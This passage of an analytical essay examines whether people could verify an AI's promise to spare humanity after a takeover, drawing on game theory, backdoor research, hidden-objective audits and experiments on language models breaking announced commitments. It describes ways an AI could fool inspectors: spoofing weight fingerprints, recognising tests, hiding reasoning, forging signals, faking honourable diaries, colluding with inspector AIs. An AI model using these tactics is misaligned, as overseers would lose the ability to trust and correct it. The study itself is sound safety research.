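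Cooperation that depends on matching code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which a program defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an irrelevant comment. People and an AI could never match, so they would need a rule based on what the other side will do rather than on how its code is written.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

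The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) requires the proof to follow from a fixed set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so axioms about numbers are enough to prove facts about what a program does and about what is provable.

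When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so they seem to be deadlocked. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this. Löb showed that, for any statement *X*, if the axioms prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", they also prove *X*.

Axioms like these can't establish their own reliability in general. They can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" only when they can also prove *X* itself, even though that condition looks harmless.

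Call the two FairBots F and G. Let *A* be the statement "F cooperates with G" and *B* the statement "G cooperates with F".

1. G cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*. Anyone who has read G's code can therefore prove "if *A* is provable, then *B* is true". F's code gives "if *B* is provable, then *A* is true".
2. A proof of the combined statement "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each half. So "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B* are true" is itself provable.
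3. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" in place of *X*. So "*A* and *B*" is provable.
4. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, finds one and cooperates.

The two programs could be written in different languages, because the argument depends only on what they do. A defector can't exploit FairBot, since FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists for a defector.

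Such results are easy to misjudge, even for someone who can read the whole program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that, unlike FairBot, cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. This sounds more generous than FairBot, but whereas Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate, it supplies a proof that two of these programs will both defect, so they do.

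A real program also has to stop searching for proofs at some point. In another of their examples, a program with the generous default meets one that always defects. With a limit of ten characters per proof, the first program finds no proof that its opponent defects, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds one and defects. Versions of FairBot with a limited search still cooperate with each other when the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem.

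### Cooperating on partial information

Nobody expects people to understand an AI as completely as one FairBot understands another. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly. They also gave the programs a level of caution, which is how sure a program must be that its opponent is one it would cooperate with before it cooperates. They then simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common.

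Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When the programs required a probability of 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 if the clues came from how the programs behaved, and at 0.07 if they came from the text of the code. When they required 0.8 and the clues came from behaviour, all the programs defected at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

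People deciding whether to surrender may not need certainty, because the promise only has to offer better odds than a war. So even a partial view of the AI's workings could help them. But the experiment used eight small programs that couldn't change after submission or choose which clues to reveal, and an AI at war could probably do both.

### What people would need to know

A human who wanted to do what FairBot does would need five things, which the rules of the game give to FairBot for free.

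| What people would need | How FairBot gets it |
|---|---|
| The whole program that will make the decision | The other player's code is its input |
| A property that means "people survive" | It only has to predict one move |
| A proof or reliable test of that property | A proof exists, and it can search for it |
| Assurance that this program is the one in control | The game runs the code that the players submitted |
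| Assurance that copies and successors are also bound | The game ends after one move |

Someone who has the file of a trained neural network can see every number in it without understanding what the numbers do. A large network may contain billions of these numbers, called *weights*, and training sets their values without a programmer choosing them. Levine notes that even the engineers who design such systems often can't follow their thinking, except by reading the text the systems write while working on a problem. The network is also only part of the program, and its behaviour depends on its instructions, its stored memories and the other software it can use.

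Ordinary code is easier to read, and AI systems can help. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive titles, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. In a separate experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other and could read their opponents' earlier code. Models told to deceive did little better than their opponents.

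An AI might therefore put its weapons under the control of a short program that anyone could read. The program would be much easier to inspect than the AI itself. But an AI that could write the program could also replace it, or build other weapons that the program did not control.

A promise that people will survive covers the whole world for an unlimited time, whereas FairBot only has to prove a statement about one move in one game. Before anyone could prove that an AI would keep such a promise, someone would have to define who counts as a person, how many must live and whether the AI may let people starve. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise the idea of simply running an AI through a theorem prover. They know of no theorem that could be proved about an AI acting in an unknown environment and would also mean, in ordinary terms, that things will go well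 for everyone.

Survival is a narrower property than that, and people could narrow it further, for instance by proving that a particular controller never sends a launch command to a particular group of missiles. Such a proof could be sound but would not cover any other way of killing people. Levine gives a small example of the same gap, in which a tool produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician meant to prove.

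Researchers have proved things about neural networks, but mostly narrow things about small ones. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 internal units each. It also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is sure to stay fast as the networks grow. Later methods handle larger networks, but they usually prove only that small changes to a given input won't change the answer, which is far from a guarantee of how an AI would treat people after winning a war.

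Tests are easier. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests, people can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 3 in 10,000 cases like those tested. But they care about what the AI will do once it has won and nobody can stop it, and they can only simulate that situation.

Some programs also cooperate by testing each other. Levine describes a kind that runs the other program and responds to what it does. A small fraction of the time it acts without running anything, so that two such programs don't simulate each other for ever. If that fraction were 5 per cent, the chain would end after about twenty steps on average. The test works because a simulated program receives the same input as a real one. But an AI might be able to tell a simulated victory from a real one, and behave well only in the simulation.

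Cryptographers have shown that some hidden behaviour may be practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client and builds in a secret trigger that changes the model's answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a client who can only query the model has no feasible way to discover the trigger. For certain simple kinds of network, even a client with all the weights and training data can't discover it.

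Some dangerous tendencies may still be detectable. Someone has to build the trigger deliberately, so an AI that merely picked up bad goals during training may not be protected in this way. The result matters most for an AI that designed its own successor or prepared the version people would inspect, because it would be in the contractor's position.

Even if inspectors read a network and conclude that it would spare people, they also need to know that this network runs the factories and weapons. Patell and Guest discuss a similar difficulty for states in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. The rivals would have to verify that the known AI systems lacked the ability or inclination to do so, and that there were no unknown ones. Ruling out unknown systems might require tracking large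 amounts of computing hardware across the country.

Patell and Guest add that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a system refuse certain requests. An inspection would therefore have to show that nobody had altered the system since that training. People could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it later, but an AI that ran the computers could report the old fingerprint while running different weights, so the inspectors would need hardware that the AI couldn't tamper with. They would also have to consider machines the AI had already built, since a weapon may still work after the AI has changed its mind.

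**Copies and successors.** AI systems already help develop new AI systems. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which a system may help build a successor only if the successor will be subject to the same rule. In principle this protects every later generation, but small risks of failure accumulate. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the rule, the chance that it would survive a hundred generations would be about 37 per cent. Patell and Guest also warn that a rule nobody can remove would be dangerous if its designers had made a mistake in it.

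If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a young AI can't make promises for the superintelligence it grows into, inspectors would also have to judge a mind that doesn't exist yet. An AI that had nearly finished growing would mostly avoid this problem, but it would be harder to inspect against its will.

### What inspectors can do now

In 2025 Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded through a mix of questioning the model, searching its training data and studying its internal workings. The fourth, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, failed.

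This is encouraging for developers, who have their own models' weights and training records, but less so for people at war with an AI, who might be able to do no more than the fourth team. The researchers had also planted a single goal for the teams to find, and the model had not prepared itself for inspection.

There is also evidence that models can recognise tests. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Much more capable models have appeared since, so 0.83 is probably not a good guide to what they can do. A model that recognises a test may still behave honestly, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it would do outside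 the test.

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can read it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two such systems on questions with hints. When a hint affected the answer, one system mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent. The written reasoning is still useful. Investigators of the July 2026 incident, in which a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on what the agents had written to themselves while planning the attack.

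Levine reported in September 2026 that new models can do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them very hard for people to monitor. If that continues, people could lose their most readable source of evidence just as AI systems become powerful enough for their promises of human survival to matter.

An imperfect inspection could still change what people should do, as a costly signal could. With the earlier starting trust of 10 per cent, and 95 per cent of promise-keepers passing, a pass would raise trust to 17 per cent if half of eliminators also passed, and to 21 per cent if 40 per cent did. The rise to 21 per cent would be enough for people with a one-in-five chance of surviving a war, but the rise to 17 per cent would not. Trust would reach 90 per cent only if no more than about one eliminator in eighty-five passed.

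An inspection could also give an eliminator a reason to bind itself. In the scoring example, suppose people stand down if the AI passes and fight if it fails. A bluff with a 40 per cent chance of passing is then worth 94 points, and a binding promise with a 95 per cent chance is worth 98.55. Critch and colleagues note that some programs of FairBot's kind give others a reason to make themselves easy to read. People would create the same incentive by refusing to surrender without an inspection, if the inspection could tell a bound AI from a bluffing one. The audits and tests of 2025 measured something much easier than that.

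### Tools that the AI supplies

Yudkowsky and Soares object that people couldn't tell whether inspection tools supplied by an AI worked. This is a serious objection to software meant to translate an AI's thoughts into English, because an inaccurate translation might look just like an accurate one.

Mathematical proofs are different because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Duclaux and colleagues used AI systems to write some of their proofs about programs, then had Lean, a proof-checking program, verify every step. They didn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, since Lean rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. In principle, people could likewise accept a proof from an eliminator without trusting the eliminator.

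People would still have to understand what the proof was about. An AI could prove a true theorem that didn't imply survival, or one that relied on an unrealistic description of its computers. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have often fooled themselves about which arrangements would guarantee an AI's good behaviour, even without an AI trying to mislead them. With a proof, people would have to check the statement and its assumptions instead of the AI's reasoning. That is a smaller job, but they would have to do it without the AI's help, since it would have the most reason to mislead them.

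### Who controls the enforcer

If people can't verify the AI itself, they might try to set up an outside mechanism that would punish a betrayal. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which a third party holds assets that a state loses if it breaks its word. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone, so to attack without losing them, the United States would have to seize them at the same time.

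In the scoring example, killing everyone gains the AI one point. Suppose it has deposited hardware worth *D* points and has a chance *x* of recovering it after a betrayal. The deposit deters the AI if

(1 − *x*)*D* > 1.

If the AI is 90 per cent likely to recover the hardware, the deposit must be worth more than ten points. If it would gain only a billionth of its resources by killing people, as Christiano guessed, even a tiny deposit that it was likely to recover would be enough. The enforcer can therefore be weaker than the AI, as long as it can destroy something the AI would miss.

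But a deposit loses its value if the AI can make more of what it deposited. Patell and Guest expect this problem even for a state, because resources that seem enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. They also note that a state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can attack the next day. Chips that stayed abroad but could still be used would avoid this, as long as the state still needed them.

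No human could be a neutral third party to a promise not to exterminate humanity, either. If the AI attacked one country, another could destroy the AI's deposit, but an attack on everyone would include the people holding it, so the punishment would have to be automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to a country's military data centres when sensors detect that the country has struck first. For an AI, the switch might cut the power unless living people kept renewing a signal. The AI could get around this by keeping a few people alive to send the signal, or by learning to forge it. Because people might set off the switch without cause, the AI would probably also want control over the sensors that people needed to protect from it.

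Locks inside computer chips could limit what an AI can run. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such technology might take several years to develop. They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect correctly whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A limit on where a weapon can operate is simpler to enforce because the weapon only has to detect its position. Any such lock would have to cover nearly all of the AI's weapons and chips, including those it made later. Once the AI ran its own factories, people would need a way to control what they produced.

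Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a more ambitious arrangement, in which two superintelligent AIs could supervise the construction of a third that both understood and trusted. The two AIs could hand it power in small steps until it could carry out their deal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by having a child, except that the AIs would know exactly what they were creating.

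People and an AI could try to build a third system together, but the AI would understand the design much better than people would. If the third system were weaker than the AI, the AI might be able to overpower it. If it were stronger, people's survival would depend on it instead, and it would be just as hard for them to verify. Building it in stages would let people watch how it behaved with a little power, but they still wouldn't know how it would behave once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

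### Deals between AIs

Two AIs might not face these difficulties. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests they could develop tools to verify each other's commitments, or learn about them through a server that both trusted. They could also retrain themselves or build successors that had to follow the terms. He doesn't assume that AIs will be able to read each other's code in full, and he expects their ability to make and check commitments to develop over time.

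AIs whose policies are easier to read would not always be more peaceful. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI commits to demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight over any disagreement. An AI with a more accommodating policy would lose everything because its opponent could read that policy. He also describes AIs that might temporarily refuse to learn about the other side's commitments so that a threat couldn't influence them. People who planned to surrender on certain terms would have a similar reason to hide those terms from the AI.

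Levine warns that AIs that can read each other might also collude against the humans they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. This is a problem for using one AI to inspect another. Transparency made cooperation possible in the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, and in a real inspection it would help the inspector reach an agreement with the AI it was inspecting. An inspector that was less capable, had been trained separately and could not communicate freely would be safer, but it might understand less.

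Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans can't take part in FairBot-style deals. In a variant of their used-car comparison, the salesman is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. An AI might likewise keep its word only with parties that can tell whether it will, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would cheat humans.

Their argument is strong as a description of what people can do today, but it doesn't show that people could never do better. FairBots have to predict each other because they move at the same time. People who surrender act before the AI decides whether to spare them, so only the people have to predict. They don't need a proof either, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning. People need a method that approves AIs that will keep their promises noticeably more often than it approves AIs that won't, and that still works on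 an AI trying to defeat it.

Such a method would be most useful before a conflict, while developers still had the AI's weights and training records and controlled the computers it ran on. They could compare it with earlier versions, test copies that had no contact with each other, and shut it down if they found something wrong. After the AI escaped, it could choose which copy to show them.

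## Promise-keeping as a value or a rule of decision

Inspectors who could read an AI's workings would still have to decide what to look for. Affection for people would be reassuring, but an AI without it might also keep its promises, just as someone can repay a debt to a person he dislikes. The AI might value keeping promises, and so count breaking one as a loss whatever it gained by doing so. It might follow a rule of decision that requires it to keep a promise even when breaking it would gain more. Or it might start with neither and, before promising anything, alter itself into a system that would keep its promise.

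### The driver in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in a desert, and the only other driver around stops. The man has no money with him, so he promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. He cares only about his own interests and can't lie convincingly. He knows that paying will gain him nothing once he is home. The driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there.

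A man who would pay after the ride gets home, poorer but alive. A selfish man would most like a free ride, but nobody who can read him will give him one. An AI that people could read perfectly would be in the same position. They would see any plan to kill them and fight, so the AI couldn't get the 100 points for betrayal. It could get 99 by being the kind that spares people who comply, or 90 by being any other kind, and it could prefer 99 without caring about people.

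Some decision theorists argue that an agent should follow the policy that does best given that others may predict it, even if a different act would have a better result when the time comes. An AI that followed this rule would spare people who stood down only because they could tell that it would spare them. But the rule gives it no reason to spare people who would have stood down for any AI that made the same promise. An AI that valued keeping promises for its own sake would spare people in both cases.

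### How readable the AI has to be

Real people are neither transparent nor opaque. David Gauthier called them "translucent" in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and worked out how well they would need to read one another for honesty to pay. He compared cheats, who break agreements whenever they gain by it, with conditional cooperators, who keep agreements with anyone they expect to do the same. Suppose cheating a cooperator is worth 1, cooperating is worth 2/3, having no agreement is worth 1/3 and being cheated is worth 0. Let *k* be the share of cooperators in the population, *m* the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, and *e* the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator. Then

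a cooperator expects 1/3 + *km*/3 − (1 − *k*)*e*/3, and a cheat expects 1/3 + 2*ke*/3.

The cooperator does better when

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*k*.

If half the population are cooperators, they have to recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth are cooperators, they have to recognise each other more than eleven times as often.

The ratio can be much lower for an AI seeking a surrender, because it would gain little by cheating. Let *m* now be the chance that people stand down for an AI that would keep its word, and *e* the chance that they stand down for one that wouldn't. The AI does better by keeping its word when *m*/*e* is more than 10/9, as in the choice between a binding promise and a bluff. It would be enough for people to stand down for 60 per cent of the AIs that would keep their word and 50 per cent of those that wouldn't.

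People would need to be much better judges than that before surrendering made sense. If one AI in ten kept its promises, a judgement this weak would raise their trust only from 10 to about 12 per cent. An AI could therefore have good reason to become trustworthy while people still had good reason to fight it.

### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises doubt about whether an agent can become trustworthy simply by deciding to be. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she passes, she will receive the money before the afternoon and can keep it without drinking the toxin.

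Kavka thought she would probably fail. She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and people can't sincerely intend to do something they expect to have no reason to do. The offer also rules out tricks, such as having herself hypnotised or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

For an eliminator, the equivalent of the afternoon in Kavka's toxin puzzle is the time after people have disarmed. It expects to gain a point by killing them then, so if Kavka is right, it can't sincerely intend to spare them, however much it would gain now from having that intention.

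Gauthier disagreed with Kavka, arguing in his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten* that an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than it would have been without the plan. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle should drink. An AI that spares people gets 99 points, against the 90 it would have had without their trust, so it should keep its promise. A defender of Kavka can reply that once people have trusted the AI, the 90 is no longer an option, and the AI is choosing between 99 for keeping its promise and 100 for breaking it. People could rely on Gauthier's reasoning only if they knew that the AI accepted it.

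Even then, the AI would no longer have to keep its promise under Gauthier's test if the chance that survivors would build a rival AI rose above one in eleven, because sparing them would then be worth less than fighting.

Kavka's ban on hypnosis doesn't apply to an AI that can edit its own software. Such an AI might be able to give itself a reason to keep its word, which is the third possibility above.

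### The case against AI honour

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs are unlikely to value promises as people do. A reputation for keeping promises benefits people, but only much later, and natural selection had trouble finding genes that make someone honest only when his reputation is at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve, which is why people sometimes keep promises that do not benefit them, and occasionally even choose death over dishonour. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, will give AIs the same general dislike.

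They compare promise-keeping to curiosity. A capable AI will learn to investigate things it doesn't understand because that is useful, but it needn't enjoy murder mysteries. Likewise, it can make deals and protect its reputation without minding a betrayal that nobody can punish. Training an AI on examples of kept promises might give it some related preference, but they expect that preference to resemble promise-keeping about as closely as a taste for ice cream resembles a wish to have children.

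They also point out that humans are inconsistent about honour. Cultures differ over whether promises to strangers count, and people who profess honour often abandon it when power is very unequal. In the eighteenth century, Britain's East India Company backed Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, in his bid to become its ruler, but before long the company was effectively ruling Bengal itself.

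The evolutionary argument is weaker for systems trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training may lead weaker AIs to keep deals. They describe the honourable manner as a mask that still has a lot of control over what the AI does, and they predict that it will fail once the AI becomes superintelligent. Their comparison with a promise made at age four supports that prediction, which nobody has been able to test.

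They expect any such preference to be distorted. That matters less for a promise of survival than for a promise of a wonderful future, because survival requires much less to go right. But the result could still be very bad. An AI with an odd idea of promise-keeping might think that a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, or a store of frozen embryos, was enough.

### The "Honorable AI" proposal

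A writer who posts as Kaarel on the forum LessWrong is more hopeful. *Honorable AI* proposes finding or making an AI that has roughly human-level abilities, could quickly and carefully improve itself until it was able to take over the world, and would keep its promises even in extreme situations. People would then offer it a deal. The AI would stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence for 1,000 years, disturbing human life as little as possible, and afterwards humans and the AI would each take half of the universe. If it agreed, they would let it act in the world and grow. If it refused, it could carry on as before for a while, but people would eventually pause it.

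Kaarel thinks an AI could make a credible promise without caring about humans, as long as it never lied and could change itself into an agent that would do a particular thing. When asked whether it will keep the deal, such an AI can truthfully say no, or it can change itself and truthfully say yes. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it will change itself. This answers Kavka's puzzle, but only if the AI is already honest and able to change itself.

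The AI would give up a lot by keeping the deal. If refusing is worth 0 to the AI, keeping the deal 50 and breaking it 100, then keeping it is the better policy only if people are more than twice as likely to trust an honourable AI as a dishonourable one. The AI would give up much less by keeping a promise merely to spare people, so a much smaller difference in trust would be enough. Kaarel makes a similar distinction about people. Kaarel couldn't at present promise to do a thousand years' work for a group of aliens, but might be able to promise not to kill them.

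Honourable AIs may be very rare. Kaarel imagines evolution running on many planets and guesses that at least one in ten billion of the creatures with human-level intelligence would be honourable enough. A commenter puts the figure between one in a thousand and one in ten million. Suppose a test passes half of the honourable candidates. For most of the AIs that pass to be honourable, the test could pass at most one in 2,000 of the others at the commenter's higher figure, and one in 20 million at the lower. People with only a one-in-five chance of surviving a war could accept four times as many false passes. Both rates are guesses about imaginary planets, and the AIs that companies build may be nothing like a random sample of evolved minds.

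Kaarel would look for evidence in what candidates wrote when they didn't know anyone outside was reading, such as essays on the hitchhiker problem or private notes about honesty. The candidates wouldn't have to be perfectly readable. Kaarel adapts Parfit's story so that the driver watches stranded travellers through binoculars, or listens from a distance as they talk to themselves about what they would do. A driver who was usually right, and who drove past anyone he was unsure of, would still give people a reason to be the kind who pay.

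The discussion under the post raises several difficulties, some of which Kaarel had already conceded:

- A commenter called TsviBT suspects, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that a clever mind would be honest only with those who can tell the difference. TsviBT also asks whether anyone should keep a promise to aliens that eat their own babies, if tricking them would work. Kaarel replies that a mind might deal dishonestly with new strangers as it grew and still keep its old commitments, which is all the plan needs.
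- Growth might also change what the AI thinks it owes. TsviBT has gone back on one major commitment in the past decade, after thinking it over, and still believes that this was right. Kaarel argues that the AI might not need to grow much, since a very able human mind running 100 times faster could perhaps do the job.
- Another commenter doubts that people who write essays in favour of honour behave better than others, and suggests checking this with AIs, because researchers can put thousands of fresh copies into the same strange situation.
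- An AI facing a very bad outcome if it says no may think that it is allowed to lie. Kaarel's reply is that the offer is fair, but an AI that people were trying to destroy would have a much better excuse.

Kaarel also considers asking several AIs to bid for the deal, but notes that the dishonourable ones would win, because an AI that doesn't intend to keep its promise can offer anything. People would have some reason to suspect an AI that demanded surrender and promised paradise, since an AI that planned to eliminate them could promise paradise as easily as bare survival.

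TsviBT thinks that making an honourable AI would involve much of the difficulty of making one that accepts human correction. Kaarel thinks honour is the easier target, but he doesn't know how to make such an AI and doubts that simply rewarding honourable behaviour in training would work. Kaarel also has no version of the plan that anyone could finish before someone else built a dangerous AI.

### How present models treat their commitments

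Researchers have begun to measure whether language models do what they say they will. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. In one, diners split a bill equally. With five diners, each gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. The researchers told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its real choice.

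The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates for individual models from 29 to 68 per cent. When a model could gain by breaking its word at the group's expense, it did so 38.4 per cent of the time. In most cases where a model broke its word, its written reasoning didn't acknowledge this. But the models hadn't chosen the announcements themselves, and their instructions told them to maximise their payout. The result shows that models don't automatically treat an announcement as binding, which is weaker than showing that they break promises they chose to make.

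Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed the first limitation. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, and each agent wrote a private plan, made its own announcement and then acted. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (reward depends on the group's lowest effort) | 61.9% (someone must volunteer to bear a cost) |
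| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward depends on the group's lowest effort) | 96.7% (shared restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishing lake) | 98.6% (bar that is fun only when uncrowded) |

In the cases with the highest rates, agents had already planned in private to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The shared bill also shows that agents can become honest without showing more restraint. When Claude and GPT agents played together, about nine in ten of them first announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still ordered the same food and earned 2 each instead of 3. An AI that became honest in this way would stop promising to spare people, but it wouldn't necessarily spare them.

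A contract is closer to a promise that has to be kept later. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of simulated payments and deliveries. The models broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of runs, even when the terms were easy to meet. When the researchers told them not to, or introduced institutional incentives against it, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, and the models earned less. It is encouraging that developers can change such behaviour so easily, but the improvement came from instructions and incentives that an AI might no longer have once it had escaped human control.

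OpenAI's o3 may have shown some restraint toward its allies in *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) found that o3 clearly outscored a rival model, Kimi K2, when players couldn't negotiate, but had only a small and statistically uncertain lead when they could. The researchers suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. They didn't test that explanation directly, and o3 might simply have been worse at negotiating than at the rest of the game.

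A sincere promise-keeper can also be wrong about when it is free of its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examined group chats in which someone tells an AI agent that it no longer has to do what it promised. Smaller models kept their promises even after being released by the person they had promised. Larger models, and those that reason at length, dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they could. Giving them an explicit rule about who may release a promise corrected this. If an AI made a promise to all of humanity, it isn't obvious who could release it, and a few collaborators might claim to speak for everyone.

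None of these models had grown stronger between making a promise and having to keep it, and nothing serious depended on what they did. The prompts in both sets of games told them to pursue their own payoff, and *When Agents Lie* warns against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems. The experiments still count against the idea that training on human writing automatically produces a firm habit of keeping one's word. They don't show whether a far more capable AI would have one, because greater ability could make it more consistent in keeping promises or better at choosing when to break them.

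### What an eliminator could do to itself

An eliminator that sincerely came to value keeping its promise would stop being an eliminator, even if it still preferred a world without people. But unlike Kaarel's honest AI, an eliminator can lie. It has a reason to change only if people would be noticeably more likely to believe it afterwards, as with any other way of binding itself.

The AI would also have a reason to change its values as little as possible. Suppose killing everyone is worth 100 points to it and sparing them is worth 99. If it makes itself count a broken promise as a loss of 2 points, killing everyone is worth only 98, so it spares them. But if it later sees more than about a 1 per cent chance that survivors will build a rival that takes everything, sparing them is worth less than 98 and it kills them. With a loss of 5 points, the limit is about 4 per cent. The AI would have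 been sincere in both cases, so people would need to know how much it valued its promise, what it understood the promise to mean and whether that value would expire.

If the new value was strong enough, the AI would not want to remove it after winning, because it would judge the removal by the values it had then and see that it would lead to a broken promise. That protection depends on the change reaching the part of the system that judges outcomes. If the AI only gave itself a habit of sparing people and left its old scoring in place, it could delete the habit once it became inconvenient. Even a deep change might not survive a long period of self-improvement. *Honorable AI* suggests that most people, given easy ways to enhance themselves, would accidentally lose their own values, though Kaarel thinks a careful mind starting near the top of the human range could avoid this.

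Kaarel's method for finding honourable AIs depends on the AIs not knowing that anyone is looking for them, because an AI that knows has a reason to fake the signs. An eliminator at war with people would know, and it could write essays that sound honourable, keep a diary of good resolutions and announce that it had rewritten itself. People could not tell from the announcement alone whether it was true.

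## Reputation with other agents

Even without changing itself, an AI may keep a promise because others would deal with it on worse terms if it broke one. Merchants and governments often keep agreements for this reason. People can rely on this incentive without reading the AI's mind, but they need to know who will deal with the AI afterwards and how those parties would respond to a massacre of humans.

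### Why the last round is different

Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate, nothing if both defect, and 3 for defecting alone. Each round is followed by another with probability *w*. One player uses Tit for Tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. An opponent who always cooperates expects a total of 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*). An opponent who always defects gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Always cooperating therefore earns more when *w* is greater than one third.

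Cooperation breaks down if both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the tenth, so both defect there. Cooperating in the ninth then can't win cooperation in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a tournament organiser can fix this by randomising the number of rounds, and that people in ordinary life rarely know that they will never meet again.

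An AI that kills everyone doesn't have to wait for the last round, because the killing ends its game with humans and sets *w* for that game to zero, whatever it was before.

While some people are still fighting, they can see how the AI treats those who surrender, which gives it a reason to treat them well. Suppose ten cities are at war with the AI and one surrenders. In the scoring example, an eliminator gains ten points if nobody resists, or about one point per city. If it killed the people of the first city at once, it could lose the nine points it hoped to gain from the rest. It would do better to treat the first nine cities well and kill everyone after the tenth surrendered. A promise-keeper would also treat the first nine well, so the tenth could learn very little from their treatment about which kind of AI it faced.

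### What a witness is worth

After the last surrender, only observers who aren't human can enforce the promise. Let *g* be what the AI gains by betraying people, *n* the chance that someone learns of the betrayal and acts on it, and *L* what the AI would then lose in future dealings. It keeps its word if

*nL* > *g*.

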